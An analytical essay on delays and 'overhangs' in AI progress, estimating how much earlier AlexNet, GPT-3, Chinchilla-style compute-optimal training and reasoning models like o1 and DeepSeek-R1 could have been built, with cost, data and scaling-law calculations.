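The 2010 costs are probably too high because Nvidia launched the GTX 580 that November, although versions with as much memory as Krizhevsky's came later. A university laboratory could have afforded any of these sums, but the last column shows a more serious obstacle. Krizhevsky spent about a year adjusting the network and retraining it, according to the University of Toronto's *the neural network that led to a nobel prize*. In 2008, the same budget would have allowed at most ten attempts in a year, so researchers could have trained AlexNet well before they could easily have found the right design.

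However, the necessary training data became available later than the computing power. In 2008 ImageNet did not exist, and the labelled collections that researchers normally used held tens of thousands of images. The contest's training set appeared in 2010. A team that started then and needed a year for tuning would have been ready for the 2011 contest, so by this estimate AlexNet came about a year later than it could have.

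That assumes the team could have managed without dropout, which Hinton's group published only a few months before the 2012 contest. Krizhevsky and colleagues found that without it their network substantially memorised its training images, but they published no error rate for that version. Karpathy's rerun allows a crude guess, because the step that introduced dropout there removed about a quarter of the remaining mistakes. If dropout did the same for AlexNet, a single network without it would have had an error rate of between 24% and 25%. That might have narrowly won the 2011 or 2012 contest, but few people would have called it a leap.

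The smaller refinements mattered less, and AlexNet could have kept a comfortable lead without any of them. Using two graphics cards instead of one lowered the top-5 error by 1.2 points, balancing the neurons' outputs lowered it by another 1.2, and overlapping the regions that the network summarises lowered it by 0.3.

### Whether the dataset was late too

If ImageNet set the date, why had nobody built it sooner? Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* recounts that Li began the project in 2007 against the advice of a mentor, who thought it far too ambitious. Li planned to hire Princeton students to check images found through web searches, and calculated that labelling them would take more than 18 years. Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website launched only a couple of years earlier for hiring people to do small online tasks, cut that to two years.

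So the full collection could hardly have existed before about 2007. But the contest used only 1.4 million of some 14 million images, including those for testing. If the 18-year estimate was for the whole collection, students could have labelled a contest-sized set in about two years without Mechanical Turk. Somebody who started in 2005 could have had the photographs by 2007, when CUDA came out, and could have paid for the training by 2008. The evidence therefore supports an overhang of at most about four years. An overhang that long would also have required a sponsor who was sure in 2005 that a million labelled photographs would be worth having, when, by Li's account, people in the field did not believe in data.

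ImageNet attracted little interest after its release. A conference accepted Li's paper in 2009, but as a poster rather than a talk. Support vector machines, an older and mathematically tidier method, won the ImageNet contests of 2010 and 2011, and the 2011 winner barely improved on the 2010 one. Li began to wonder whether the dataset was too hard for any existing method.

### The Swiss networks

In 2010, Dan Cireşan and colleagues at IDSIA, a Swiss research institute, trained a network of 12 million parameters with ordinary backpropagation on a single gaming graphics card, without convolutions or special techniques. After 114.5 hours of training on continually distorted digits, it misread 35 of the 10,000 digits in the MNIST test, a record. They suggested that progress in hardware might matter more than progress in algorithms. In *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification*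 (2011), Cireşan, Meier and colleagues moved convolutional networks onto graphics cards and set records on three standard tests, including one of small colour photographs.

Schmidhuber, who led the group, lists four contests it won between May 2011 and September 2012, in Chinese handwriting, traffic signs, image segmentation and the detection of cancer in tissue images. In the traffic sign contest, the group's error rate was 0.56%, compared with an average of 1.16% for people and 1.69% for the next best program, which came from LeCun's team.

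By February 2012 the Swiss group was training on about 939,000 images of Chinese characters in 3,755 classes, nearly as many images as in the ImageNet contest and more categories. But these images were greyscale and only 48 by 48 pixels, so each contained one sixty-fifth as many numbers as the colour images AlexNet used. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs that both groups used, their results were almost identical. Eight Swiss networks averaged together had an error rate of 11.2%, and a single small network from Toronto had about 11%.

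Schmidhuber is defending his group's claim to priority, so his account may be biased. He argues that rectified linear units and dropout were not really necessary for winning vision contests. His group's record supports this for small images but doesn't settle the question for ImageNet, where the Toronto entry was the first deep neural network. Still, if Krizhevsky had chosen another project, the Swiss group or somebody who had read its papers would probably have tried deep networks on large photographs within a year or two.

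Few people noticed the Swiss group's wins, partly because they came at tasks where success was less surprising. Banks had used LeCun's networks to read cheques since the 1990s, and one veteran of symbolic AI, commenting on the Understanding AI article, admitted having thought that neural networks could do nothing beyond character recognition. Traffic signs are also simple, standardised shapes. Vision researchers cared most about everyday photographs, and the contest let them compare AlexNet directly with their own best methods. Another reason is that the Swiss group did not present its work at the leading computer vision conference until the summer of 2012, a few months before AlexNet overshadowed it.

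### Neglect or a prompt response

Plenty of evidence shows that researchers neglected neural networks. LeCun stopped working on them between 1996 and 2002, and recalls in the Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *The Oral History of AI* that others saw those who persisted as "marginal crazy people". In the prologue to the 2017 reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the Toronto team writes that the leading vision conference had rejected a paper by LeCun and collaborators because it used neural networks. After urging a thousand researchers to buy Nvidia's graphics cards, Hinton asked the company for a free one in 2009, and it refused.

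But for most of the years when neural networks were unfashionable, the sceptics were right that the networks could not recognise objects in ordinary photographs, even if some sceptics were wrong about why. The reprint acknowledges that deep networks had needed far more labelled data and computation than anyone had in the 1980s, and it calls Li's dataset the "essential missing ingredient". Nobody could have built AlexNet in 2000, even someone convinced that neural networks would work, so neglect alone did not hold the field back.

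The 2012 advance is better read as a fairly prompt response to new data and cheap chips, delayed about a year by neglect, or up to four years if the neglect of large datasets counts as well. Lack of money explains little of the delay, because the graphics cards were cheap. Disbelief in neural networks doesn't fully explain it either, because Hinton's own group believed in them and was still slow to try ImageNet. The group also had the skills and, by 2009, a successful speech recognition network running on Nvidia hardware. Hinton credits Sutskever with the idea of entering the ImageNet contest, which had already run at least once by then.

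## GPT-3 and Chinchilla, 2017 to 2022

AlexNet ran on two $500 gaming cards, so almost any laboratory that believed in the approach could have paid for it. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, cost about $5 million in computation alone. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes a transformer with 175 billion parameters (N), trained on 300 billion tokens (D). By the formula C = 6ND, training took 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. GPT-3 had over a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2, and it could attempt tasks such as translation or three-digit addition when given a few worked examples in its prompt, with no further training.

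When OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020, the transformer was three years old, and several companies could have afforded the training run. In 2022, the Chinchilla paper, "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models", found that OpenAI and the labs that followed its approach had been using too much of their compute on bigger models and too little on more text.

### The earliest date for GPT-3

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on Nvidia's V100 chips, which came out in 2017, the same year as the transformer. *Are we in an AI overhang?*, a forum post from the summer of 2020, estimates that this took about 500 chip-years. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the pseudonymous AI writer Gwern (2020) points out that GPT-3 took only twice as much computation as OpenAI had estimated for AlphaGo Zero, a program DeepMind built in 2017 to play the board game Go.

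If computation per dollar improved by 30% a year, GPT-3 would have cost about $11 million in 2017. The forum post estimates that by 2020 Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending around $20 billion a year on research and development, and about the same amount on equipment.

Text was not much of an obstacle either. About 180 billion of GPT-3's training tokens came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. OpenAI had filtered 41 monthly snapshots from 2016 to 2019 down to 410 billion tokens and used less than half of those tokens. At an average of 10 billion tokens per snapshot, the snapshots up to late 2017 would have been enough.

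The engineering was harder. At two bytes per parameter, GPT-3 needs 350 gigabytes, far more than one V100 can hold, so OpenAI had to split both the layers and the arithmetic within each layer across many chips. AlphaGo Zero's network was small enough to avoid this problem. GPT-3's contributor list credits different people with splitting the model, saving memory, writing fast code for the chips and running the cluster. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a workshop report, notes that one participant compared the work to particle accelerator experiments, which also need many people with different skills.

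Gwern suggests that even older recurrent networks, such as LSTMs, would probably have worked with enough compute, but that seems too generous. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate a 352-fold disadvantage for LSTMs on large budgets, which would raise the training cost from $5 million to $1.8 billion. So a rich company with a good engineering team could have trained GPT-3 from about 2018, but not much earlier.

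### Belief and money in different places

Gwern attributes the delay to Google and DeepMind not believing the *scaling hypothesis*, even though they had the hardware, budgets and people. This is the view that simple networks become more generally capable as they grow, without anyone inventing a new mechanism for each ability. In this account, DeepMind expected to build intelligence piece by piece with the brain as a guide, while Google Brain, Google's own AI laboratory, wanted results it could put into products. Gwern inferred this as an outsider, from the two laboratories' publications and researchers' online posts.

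Some evidence from before GPT-3 supports the claim. Brown and colleagues quote critics who noticed that doubling the size of a model had recently gained only 1.5% on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. The critics concluded that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude was "not the path forward". GPT-3 then scored 76% without examples, eight points above the previous record, and 86% with them.

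But doubt was reasonable in 2019. Without training for the task, GPT-2 answered only 4% of the questions in one general-knowledge test. Even Gwern, who favoured scaling, thought results from several large models showed the gains starting to tail off, and was surprised when the gains continued.

OpenAI had better grounds for confidence than most. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, January 2020) showed that a language model's loss falls smoothly and predictably as its size, training text and compute increase. The GPT-3 paper credits Kaplan and McCandlish with first predicting that a giant model would keep improving. Other companies could have made the same measurements, and researchers at Baidu, a Chinese technology company, had published an early version in 2017. So other companies lacked confidence partly because they lacked evidence, which would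 have cost little to collect compared with GPT-3 itself.

Believers in scaling were short of money. OpenAI began as a nonprofit funded by donations, and according to Gwern, it created a for-profit subsidiary because it needed to pay for scale. GPT-3 ran on a cluster that Microsoft provided. Even so, when a bug left some test questions in the training text, OpenAI decided that it could not afford to train the model again.

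David Luan, whom Brown and colleagues thank for supporting the GPT-3 project early on, later worked at Google and gives a different reason for its absence. Summify's *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, a machine-written summary of a podcast interview with Luan, attributes it to Google's internal system for allocating computing, the "Brain Credit Marketplace". If each researcher controls a small share of the chips, a very large training run requires many colleagues to give up their own work. That would hold a company back even if some of its staff believed in building larger models, although a determined management could presumably have overruled the marketplace.

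Google had also trained a large transformer in 2019, T5, which had 11 billion parameters and used about a tenth of GPT-3's compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 4.1-fold yearly growth in training compute, and at that rate a tenfold increase takes about a year and seven months. OpenAI made that increase in well under a year, so by this measure GPT-3 came roughly a year ahead of the trend. It was a leap, but a smaller one than the comparison with GPT-2 suggests.

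Five months after GPT-3, according to Gwern, nobody had announced a comparable model larger than Microsoft's 17-billion-parameter one from early 2020. The first models of GPT-3's size from other organisations appeared in 2021. Rivals probably finished training some time before they published, but such a long delay, even with public proof that the method worked, suggests that assembling the team and the software took much of a year. Disbelief therefore can't explain all of the wait between 2017 and 2020.

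Doubt about scaling seems to explain more of the delay than lack of money does. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, a 2022 follow-up, Gwern recalls that the GPT-3 paper met "much scoffing" and that within two years DeepMind and Google Brain were prioritizing scale. Both labs had been rich all along, but the evidence for scaling had changed.

I estimate that GPT-3 could have been trained about two years before it was. That overhang shrinks to about one year if we count only the time after someone could have known it was worth training, because the first strong hint was GPT-2's results in early 2019.

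### How to divide a training budget

A developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a larger model and more training text, because C = 6ND means doubling one halves the other. Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most of any increase on size. In their fit, the best number of parameters grows as C^0.73 and the number of tokens as C^0.27, so a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times larger and give it only 1.8 times as much text.

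In March 2022, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022) contradicted earlier work on how to balance model size and training text. The DeepMind team trained over 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and found that the two should grow in equal proportion, so ten times the compute calls for about 3.2 times as much of each. People took from the paper a rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter.

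In one method, they fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of various sizes at each. The smallest models at a given budget lacked capacity and the largest had seen too little text, so a size in between had the lowest loss. They found that this best size grew as the compute budget raised to the power 0.49.

They also fitted the loss formula that Ho and colleagues later adapted, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β. With compute fixed, a 1% increase in N forces a 1% cut in D. The best split is where the loss saved by the larger model exactly equals the loss added by the missing text:

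αA/N^α = βB/D^β

Combining this with C = 6ND shows that the best N grows as C^(β/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, the exponent is one half. The fitted values gave exponents of 0.46 for parameters and 0.54 for text, slightly further from Kaplan's advice than an even split.

To test the result, DeepMind trained a model called Chinchilla with the same amount of compute as Gopher, then its largest language model. The table compares these two with GPT-3 and MT-NLG, a model from Microsoft and Nvidia. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, on which random guessing scores 25%.

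| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | FLOP (6ND) | LAMBADA, no examples | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10²³ | 76.2% | 43.9% |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10²³ | 74.5% | 60.0% |
| MT-NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 8.6 × 10²³ | 76.6% | – |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ | 77.4% | 67.6% |

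Chinchilla and Gopher used equal compute in training by the team's own fuller count, though the formula, which is approximate, gives Chinchilla 17% more. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and worse on four. On BIG-bench, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, it averaged 65.1% against Gopher's 54.4%. It also needed about a quarter of the computation for each word it wrote, because it had a quarter of the parameters.

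In 2021, 73 forecasters predicted on average that the best MMLU score would be 57.1% in June 2022 and 63.4% in June 2023. Chinchilla beat the second figure fifteen months early. Gopher had already passed the first, so Chinchilla's better split of compute between model size and training data was only part of what the forecasters missed.

Some of Chinchilla's lead may have other causes. The team also changed the optimiser, the mix of training text and, slightly, how text was split into tokens. Chinchilla's training text was four times as large, so it was more likely to include some of the test material, which is why the team put less weight on tests of pure text prediction. The team had only two large runs to compare, but the 400 smaller ones make it unlikely that the main result is an accident, and it got similar results on two other collections of text.

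For GPT-3's compute budget, the same rule implies a model of about 50 billion parameters trained on about 1 trillion tokens. OpenAI had prepared about 500 billion tokens, so it would have had to find more text, filter less strictly or repeat what it had.

### Where the 2020 analysis went wrong

Gundlach and colleagues, summarising later research, list three causes of the error: Kaplan's team used small models, left some parameters out of the count, and used a fixed-length warm-up. Small models made the other two problems worse.

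The uncounted parameters are the *embeddings*, a table that turns each possible token into a list of numbers. Kaplan and colleagues excluded them because the trends looked cleaner without them. One of their small models, with two layers and lists of 128 numbers, had about 390,000 parameters by their count, but the embeddings for its 50,257 tokens added another 6.4 million. In a model the size of GPT-2, the embeddings were only about 5% of the total. Leaving them out therefore made the larger model look 3,750 times the size of the smaller one, when it was actually 228 times the size.

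The warm-up is a period at the start of training when the *learning rate*, the size of each adjustment to the parameters, rises gradually from zero. Kaplan's team normally used 3,000 warm-up steps of about 524,000 tokens each, or 1.6 billion tokens. By the 20-token rule, a model with 10 million parameters should train on only 200 million tokens, so its training would have ended during the warm-up.

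Hoffmann and colleagues had already identified a related problem at the other end of the run. Training works best if the learning rate falls towards the end, but Kaplan's team used the same schedule for every model. The loss partway through a long run is higher than it would be at the same point in a run planned to stop there.

Both problems with the learning rate made short training runs look worse than they were. At small budgets, the best split between model size and text therefore seemed to include more text than it should have. Because that starting figure was too high, the need for text seemed to rise too slowly as budgets grew, and the recommended amount of text for large models was too low.

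### Why nobody corrected it for two years

Byrnes offers two reasons in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*: the mistake cost little until training runs became very large, and the experiments that would have exposed it were expensive.

The estimates fit the first reason. Ho and colleagues calculate that the better split reduces the compute needed for a given loss 1.75-fold at the scale of GPT-2 and fourfold at the scale of PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model from 2022. Interpolating between the two gives a reduction of around threefold for GPT-3. OpenAI could have reached the same loss for a little under $2 million instead of $5 million, a worthwhile saving, but a small one for a company like Google.

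The second reason is less convincing. A full study was costly. If Hoffmann's team trained ten models at each of its nine compute budgets, that part of the work alone used about a tenth of Gopher's compute. But detecting the error did not require a full study. The team also compared a model of the size Kaplan's rule recommended with one of the size its own rule recommended, both trained with 10²¹ FLOP, and the second was clearly better. At GPT-3's price per FLOP, each of those runs would have cost about $16,000. An earlier team would also have needed a reason to try the comparison and the right learning-rate schedule.

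There were reasons to try it. Kaplan's paper also contains a rule that text must grow as N^0.74 to avoid a penalty for having too little. Since N grows as C^0.73, text should grow as about C^0.54, twice the exponent in the paper's advice on dividing a budget, so the two rules eventually conflict. *Are we in an AI overhang?* mentions that, by the paper's analysis, the trend should break down at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, less than three times GPT-3's compute. The post's author suspected that the cause was a limit on the length of text the models could read or, more likely, that they had personally misunderstood something.

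Earlier practice was another clue. T5 was trained in 2019 on about 90 tokens per parameter, which is too many by the 20-token rule but proportionally closer to it than GPT-3's 1.7. Brown and colleagues write that, because of Kaplan's analysis, they trained much larger models on many fewer tokens than was typical. The field moved away from the better ratio in 2020 because it relied on that analysis, which was careful work.

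Later developers seem to have copied GPT-3's amount of training text out of habit. Hoffmann and colleagues note that most large models after GPT-3 also trained on about 300 billion tokens, whatever their size. MT-NLG had three times GPT-3's parameters, so even Kaplan's rule called for about one and a half times as much text, but its developers used slightly less. Where developers focused therefore explains the two-year delay better than money does. They were competing on the number of parameters, and few were checking whether adding parameters was the best use of compute.

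### A 3.7-fold overhang

Gundlach and colleagues attribute a 3.7-fold gain by 2023 to the correction. At the same 4.1-fold yearly growth, larger budgets would produce that gain in about eleven months. The 3.7-fold estimate assumes that developers followed Kaplan's rule before 2022 and Hoffmann's afterwards, and the team acknowledges that for many models, outsiders don't know whether this is true.

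So this overhang was real but modest. DeepMind could have trained something like Chinchilla when it trained Gopher, with the same compute and text from the same source. If nobody had noticed the error, the gain from correcting it would have kept growing, because the two rules diverge as budgets rise. But Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the gain is less than tenfold across most of the range of budgets that developers use today.

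Developers have since trained their smaller models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, from 2024, was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that Hoffmann's ratio is best only for minimizing training loss with a fixed amount of training compute, and doesn't account for the compute needed to run the model. Generating a token takes about 2N FLOP, compared with 6N to train on one, so once users have generated more than three times as many tokens as the model was trained on, running it has taken more compute than training it. A company that expects heavy use will therefore put extra compute into training to get a smaller model.

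## Reasoning models, 2020 to 2025

A company can also use more computation for each answer by having the model write out its working before it replies. A *reasoning model* is a language model trained to do this at length. OpenAI released the first, o1, in September 2024, about four years after GPT-3 users noticed that written steps led to better answers. The models of 2020 probably couldn't have learned to do what o1 did, so this probably wasn't a four-year overhang.

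### From prompt trick to product

In the summer of 2020, players of AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that ran on GPT-3, found that the model handled arithmetic better if a character in the story explained each step. They shared this in screenshots and forum posts rather than as measurements. Maxwell Nye and colleagues later had models write intermediate results on "scratchpads", mostly for problems about computer programs. The 2022 survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* places this work just before chain-of-thought prompting.

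Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) named the technique in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* and tested it on three models. They added worked solutions to the example questions in the prompt, so that a question about Roger's tennis balls came with a sentence for each step of the calculation. With eight such examples, Google's PaLM set a record on GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. It beat a version of GPT-3 that had extra training for the task and a second network to check its answers.

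Later in 2022, Kojima and colleagues dropped the examples and instead added "Let's think step by step" after the question. A GPT-3 model's accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) notes that the instruction's simplicity made the technique easy to use. The trained model already had the ability, and adding those five words was enough to elicit it. But OpenAI had trained this model further to follow instructions, so the scores don't show that the GPT-3 of 2020 could have done as well.

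The same year, Zelikman and colleagues turned the trick into a training method in *STaR*. Their model wrote out its working for each question, and they kept the attempts that reached the right answer. When an attempt failed, they gave the model the answer and asked for working that led to it. They then trained the model on the successful working and repeated the process. On a test of common sense, the model did about as well as one 30 times its size trained to answer directly.

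OpenAI announced in 2024 that it had trained o1 by reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, but published few details. The improvement was clearest on the AIME, a hard American math competition for high-school students. GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier model, scored 9.3% on the 2024 exams, and the December version of o1 scored 79.2%.

Two Chinese companies published similar models in January 2025. Moonshot AI reported 77.5% on the same papers for Kimi k1.5, which it had trained with a context window of up to 128,000 tokens. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports 79.8% for R1. Both companies already knew from o1 that the goal was reachable, so this differs from the near-simultaneous discovery that is common in science, although the timing looks similar.

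### Training on answers a program can check

DeepSeek described its method in detail. It is simplest in R1-Zero, an experimental model that DeepSeek trained before R1. The starting point was DeepSeek-V3-Base, a *base model*, which means that it had only learned to predict text. Each round of training went as follows:

1. DeepSeek took 32 questions that a program could mark, such as maths problems with known results or coding tasks with tests.
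2. The model wrote 16 different answers to each question. Every answer had to start with the working, between two markers.
3. The program gave an answer 1 point if the result was right and 0 if it was wrong, with a separate reward for following the format. It did not judge the working.
4. Each answer's score was then compared with those of the other 15 answers to the same question.
5. A small change to the parameters made the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely.

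The comparison in the fourth step uses a short formula:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Here r is one answer's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the rewards in its group of 16. Leaving the format reward aside, suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right. Each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is right, it gets +3.87, so a rare success has a stronger effect. If all 16 are wrong, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that question.

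DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 rounds, in which the model attempted about 5.3 million answers. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and to 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of several answers. In January 2025, DeepSeek had first reported a score of 71.0%, which *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) describes as comparable to that of the September 2024 version of o1.

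The model's written reasoning grew much longer during training. Words such as "mistake", "verify" and "wait" became five to seven times as common, although DeepSeek had given the model no examples of checking its own work. Presumably, answers that included a check were right more often, so training reinforced them. Scores also jumped after round 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer to 65,536 tokens.

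Training R1-Zero took 512 Nvidia H800 chips a little over eight days and cost about $202,000 at $2 per chip-hour. It used less than 4% of the chip time that DeepSeek had spent pretraining the base model. R1-Zero's output was awkward to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek made R1 by adding readable examples and further rounds of training.

### Whether the ability was already there

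That a cheap procedure can raise a score from 15.6% to 77.9% suggests that much of the ability was already in the base model. DeepSeek agrees, writing that pretrained models have "substantial potential for complex reasoning tasks". Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many attempts at each problem.

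Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem in one attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256. Models trained by reinforcement learning did better than their base models when k was small, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a maths test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the score on single attempts from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share of problems solved within 256 attempts.

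By this account, the training makes good answers more frequent but adds no new ones, and even loses a few. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result, although many attempts would produce some. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the working for the hardest AIME problems that the base model had solved, and five of the six clear cases had at least one sound solution. They also found the same pattern in coding, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

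A better objection is that Yue and colleagues tested only open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and left open whether much more training would take a model beyond what its base model can do. Researchers at Nvidia trained a model for longer in *ProRL* (2025) and reported that it solved some problems its starting model failed however many attempts it had. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that training can go beyond the base model, given a suitable curriculum.

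Even if Yue and colleagues are right, the base model's ability was of little use without an answer key, because one correct answer among 256 helps only if you can tell which one it is. Taking the most common of 64 answers, which requires no answer key, raised GPT-4o's AIME score from 9.3% to only 13.4%. Reinforcement learning made the base model's ability usable, whether or not it also increased that ability.

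Cheap replications seem to support the idea of latent ability, but the best known of them relied on an existing reasoning model. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 worked problems. It scored 57% on the AIME, helped by the word "Wait", which they added whenever the model was about to stop early. The worked solutions came from one of Google's reasoning models. Training a model on a stronger model's output is called *distillation*, and Yue and colleagues found that it does give a model new abilities. Nobody could have produced those 1,000 solutions in the same way before reasoning models existed.

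Replications that used reinforcement learning directly are better evidence. DeepSeek's own run on Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, reached 47.0% on the AIME. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists three other runs that started from the same model, which scored 50.0%, 50.0% and 60.4%. So other teams could match DeepSeek's result on that model within months of its publication.

Results from very small models are less reliable. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) retested models that various teams had trained from a 1.5-billion-parameter version of R1 and found no meaningful improvement in most of them. One team's reported gains of 10% to 15% disappeared in the retest. The AIME has only 30 problems a year, so one extra correct answer adds more than three percentage points.

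### When a base model was strong enough

DeepSeek first tried the method on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, but these models began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer, and their AIME scores barely improved. The method worked only after DeepSeek moved to models with 32 billion, 230 billion and 671 billion parameters. The table shows how much the result depends on the starting model.

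| Starting model | Released | AIME 2024 score after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's early trials, 7 and 16 billion parameters | – | no meaningful gain |
| Qwen2-Math-7B | August 2024 | 22.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | September 2024 | 43.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | September 2024 | 47.0–60.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | December 2024 | 77.9% |
| MiMo-7B | 2025 | 56.4% |

Size alone doesn't explain these scores. Xiaomi's MiMo-7B did better than most of the runs on a model more than four times as large. The training recipes differed, but the text a model was first trained on probably matters a great deal. DeepSeek-V3-Base was trained on large amounts of maths and code, including many answers that OpenAI's models had written and people had posted online. GPT-3's training data included no such text.

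A weak model gets stuck because of how the formula compares answers. If a model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, a group of 16 answers has about a 15% chance of containing a success. At one success in 10,000 attempts, the chance is 0.16%, and nearly all groups give the model nothing to learn from. A developer could start with easier problems, but a model can solve those with short reasoning and might never learn to reason at length.

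The length of the reasoning was another obstacle for older models. R1 used an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning on a set of 2024 competition problems, and over 18,000 on the hardest. GPT-3 could handle only 2,048 tokens at a time, including the question, so it could not have reasoned at that length without a redesign.

So the feasible date is later than 2020 but earlier than o1. Qwen2-Math-7B came out the month before o1, so it could not have learned the behaviour from o1's answers. DeepSeek also saw substantial gains with its 230-billion-parameter model, evidently DeepSeek-V2, which it had released in May 2024. Epoch AI scores that model at 124.6 on an index of general capability, slightly below the 126.2 of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. If the index is a fair guide to how well a model responds to this training, OpenAI had a strong enough starting point about 18 months before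 it released o1. That is a big assumption, because DeepSeek-V2 may have been trained on more maths than GPT-4. OpenAI may also have had o1 or something like it working internally for some of those 18 months.

Money cannot explain much of the delay. Even at ten times what DeepSeek spent, the reinforcement learning would have cost about $2 million, less than half as much as GPT-3's training run. The main ideas were also public by the end of 2022. Researchers had published PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, in 2017, and OpenAI had used it to train language models on human preferences.

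But the right combination was not obvious. DeepSeek also tried rewarding individual steps in a solution, and searching through possible solutions as the Go program AlphaGo searched through moves. Both sound more sophisticated than rewarding only the final answer, but DeepSeek could not get either to work well at scale. On maths problems, it also found that PPO did much worse than its own algorithm with the usual setting, but nearly as well after careful tuning. A team that tried PPO in 2023 without that tuning might reasonably have concluded that the approach had little promise. The delay therefore seems to have arisen partly because researchers were looking elsewhere and partly because nobody yet had the practical knowledge, and it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

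There had been published hints that finished models could do more. Davidson and colleagues estimated in 2023 that most of the improvements they studied helped as much as increasing training compute more than fivefold, and some as much as increasing it more than twentyfold. The extra training usually cost less than 1% of the original run. A reader in 2023 could have expected a large gain but could not have known which method would produce it.

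### The effect on the rate of progress

Epoch AI's index uses the method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. In an analysis of data from September 2026, Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released o1, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. On the day of o1's release, the trend line for reasoning models was already 4.7 points above the line for non-reasoning models, equal to about nine months of progress at 6 points a year.

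Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tests whether the change is real. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to early results on four measures of capability and checked how well each predicted later results. Progress had clearly sped up on three of the measures: the index, a set of maths tests, and the length of task that AI systems can complete, as measured by the evaluator METR. The best fit was two separate lines, with a one-off jump for reasoning models and then growth two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the exact rate is uncertain.

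The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts to submit working code without outside tools, which companies have not been training them to do. Epoch also had only about a year of earlier results for comparison. The other three measures rely heavily on maths and programming, where a program can check the answers. Progress may have sped up less in work that is harder to check.

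An earlier study by Epoch AI dated the change in the index's growth to April 2024, five months before o1, with a 90% range that ended in August 2024. This is still compatible with reasoning models being the cause, because the study required the old and new trend lines to meet at the turning point and so could not represent a sudden jump. If the two lines in the September 2026 analysis are extended backwards, they cross in about February 2024. A jump in September 2024 would therefore make a joined-up line appear to bend several months too early, roughly as the study found.

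It is harder to tell how much of the faster growth came from reasoning methods. Companies began using written reasoning, more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer at about the same time, so Epoch cannot separate their effects. Epoch also counts every model released after February 2025 as a reasoning model, whatever else its developers improved.

DeepSeek-V3 and R1 allow a cleaner comparison because they share a base model. V3 scores 133.1 on the index and R1 scores 139.7. The 6.6-point difference equals about 13 months of progress at the older rate, although R1 also uses far more computation per answer. This is a reasonable estimate of the initial jump, but it doesn't explain why growth stayed fast for nearly two years afterwards.

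Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, thinks that using more computation per answer probably caused the speed-up, mostly through long reasoning learned by this kind of training. But Tillman also argues that o1 and R1 gained little from working longer than they had in training, and that companies only began to overcome this limit in the year before November 2026. If so, some of the recent growth comes from newer methods rather than from latent ability in the models of 2023.

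## DeepSeek's cheap models of 2024 and 2025

R1 was cheap to train because DeepSeek already had a strong base model, DeepSeek-V3, which had also been cheap to train. DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024. Its final training run took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, or about $5.6 million at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. GPT-3 cost about $5 million in 2020, but V3 used ten times as much computation.

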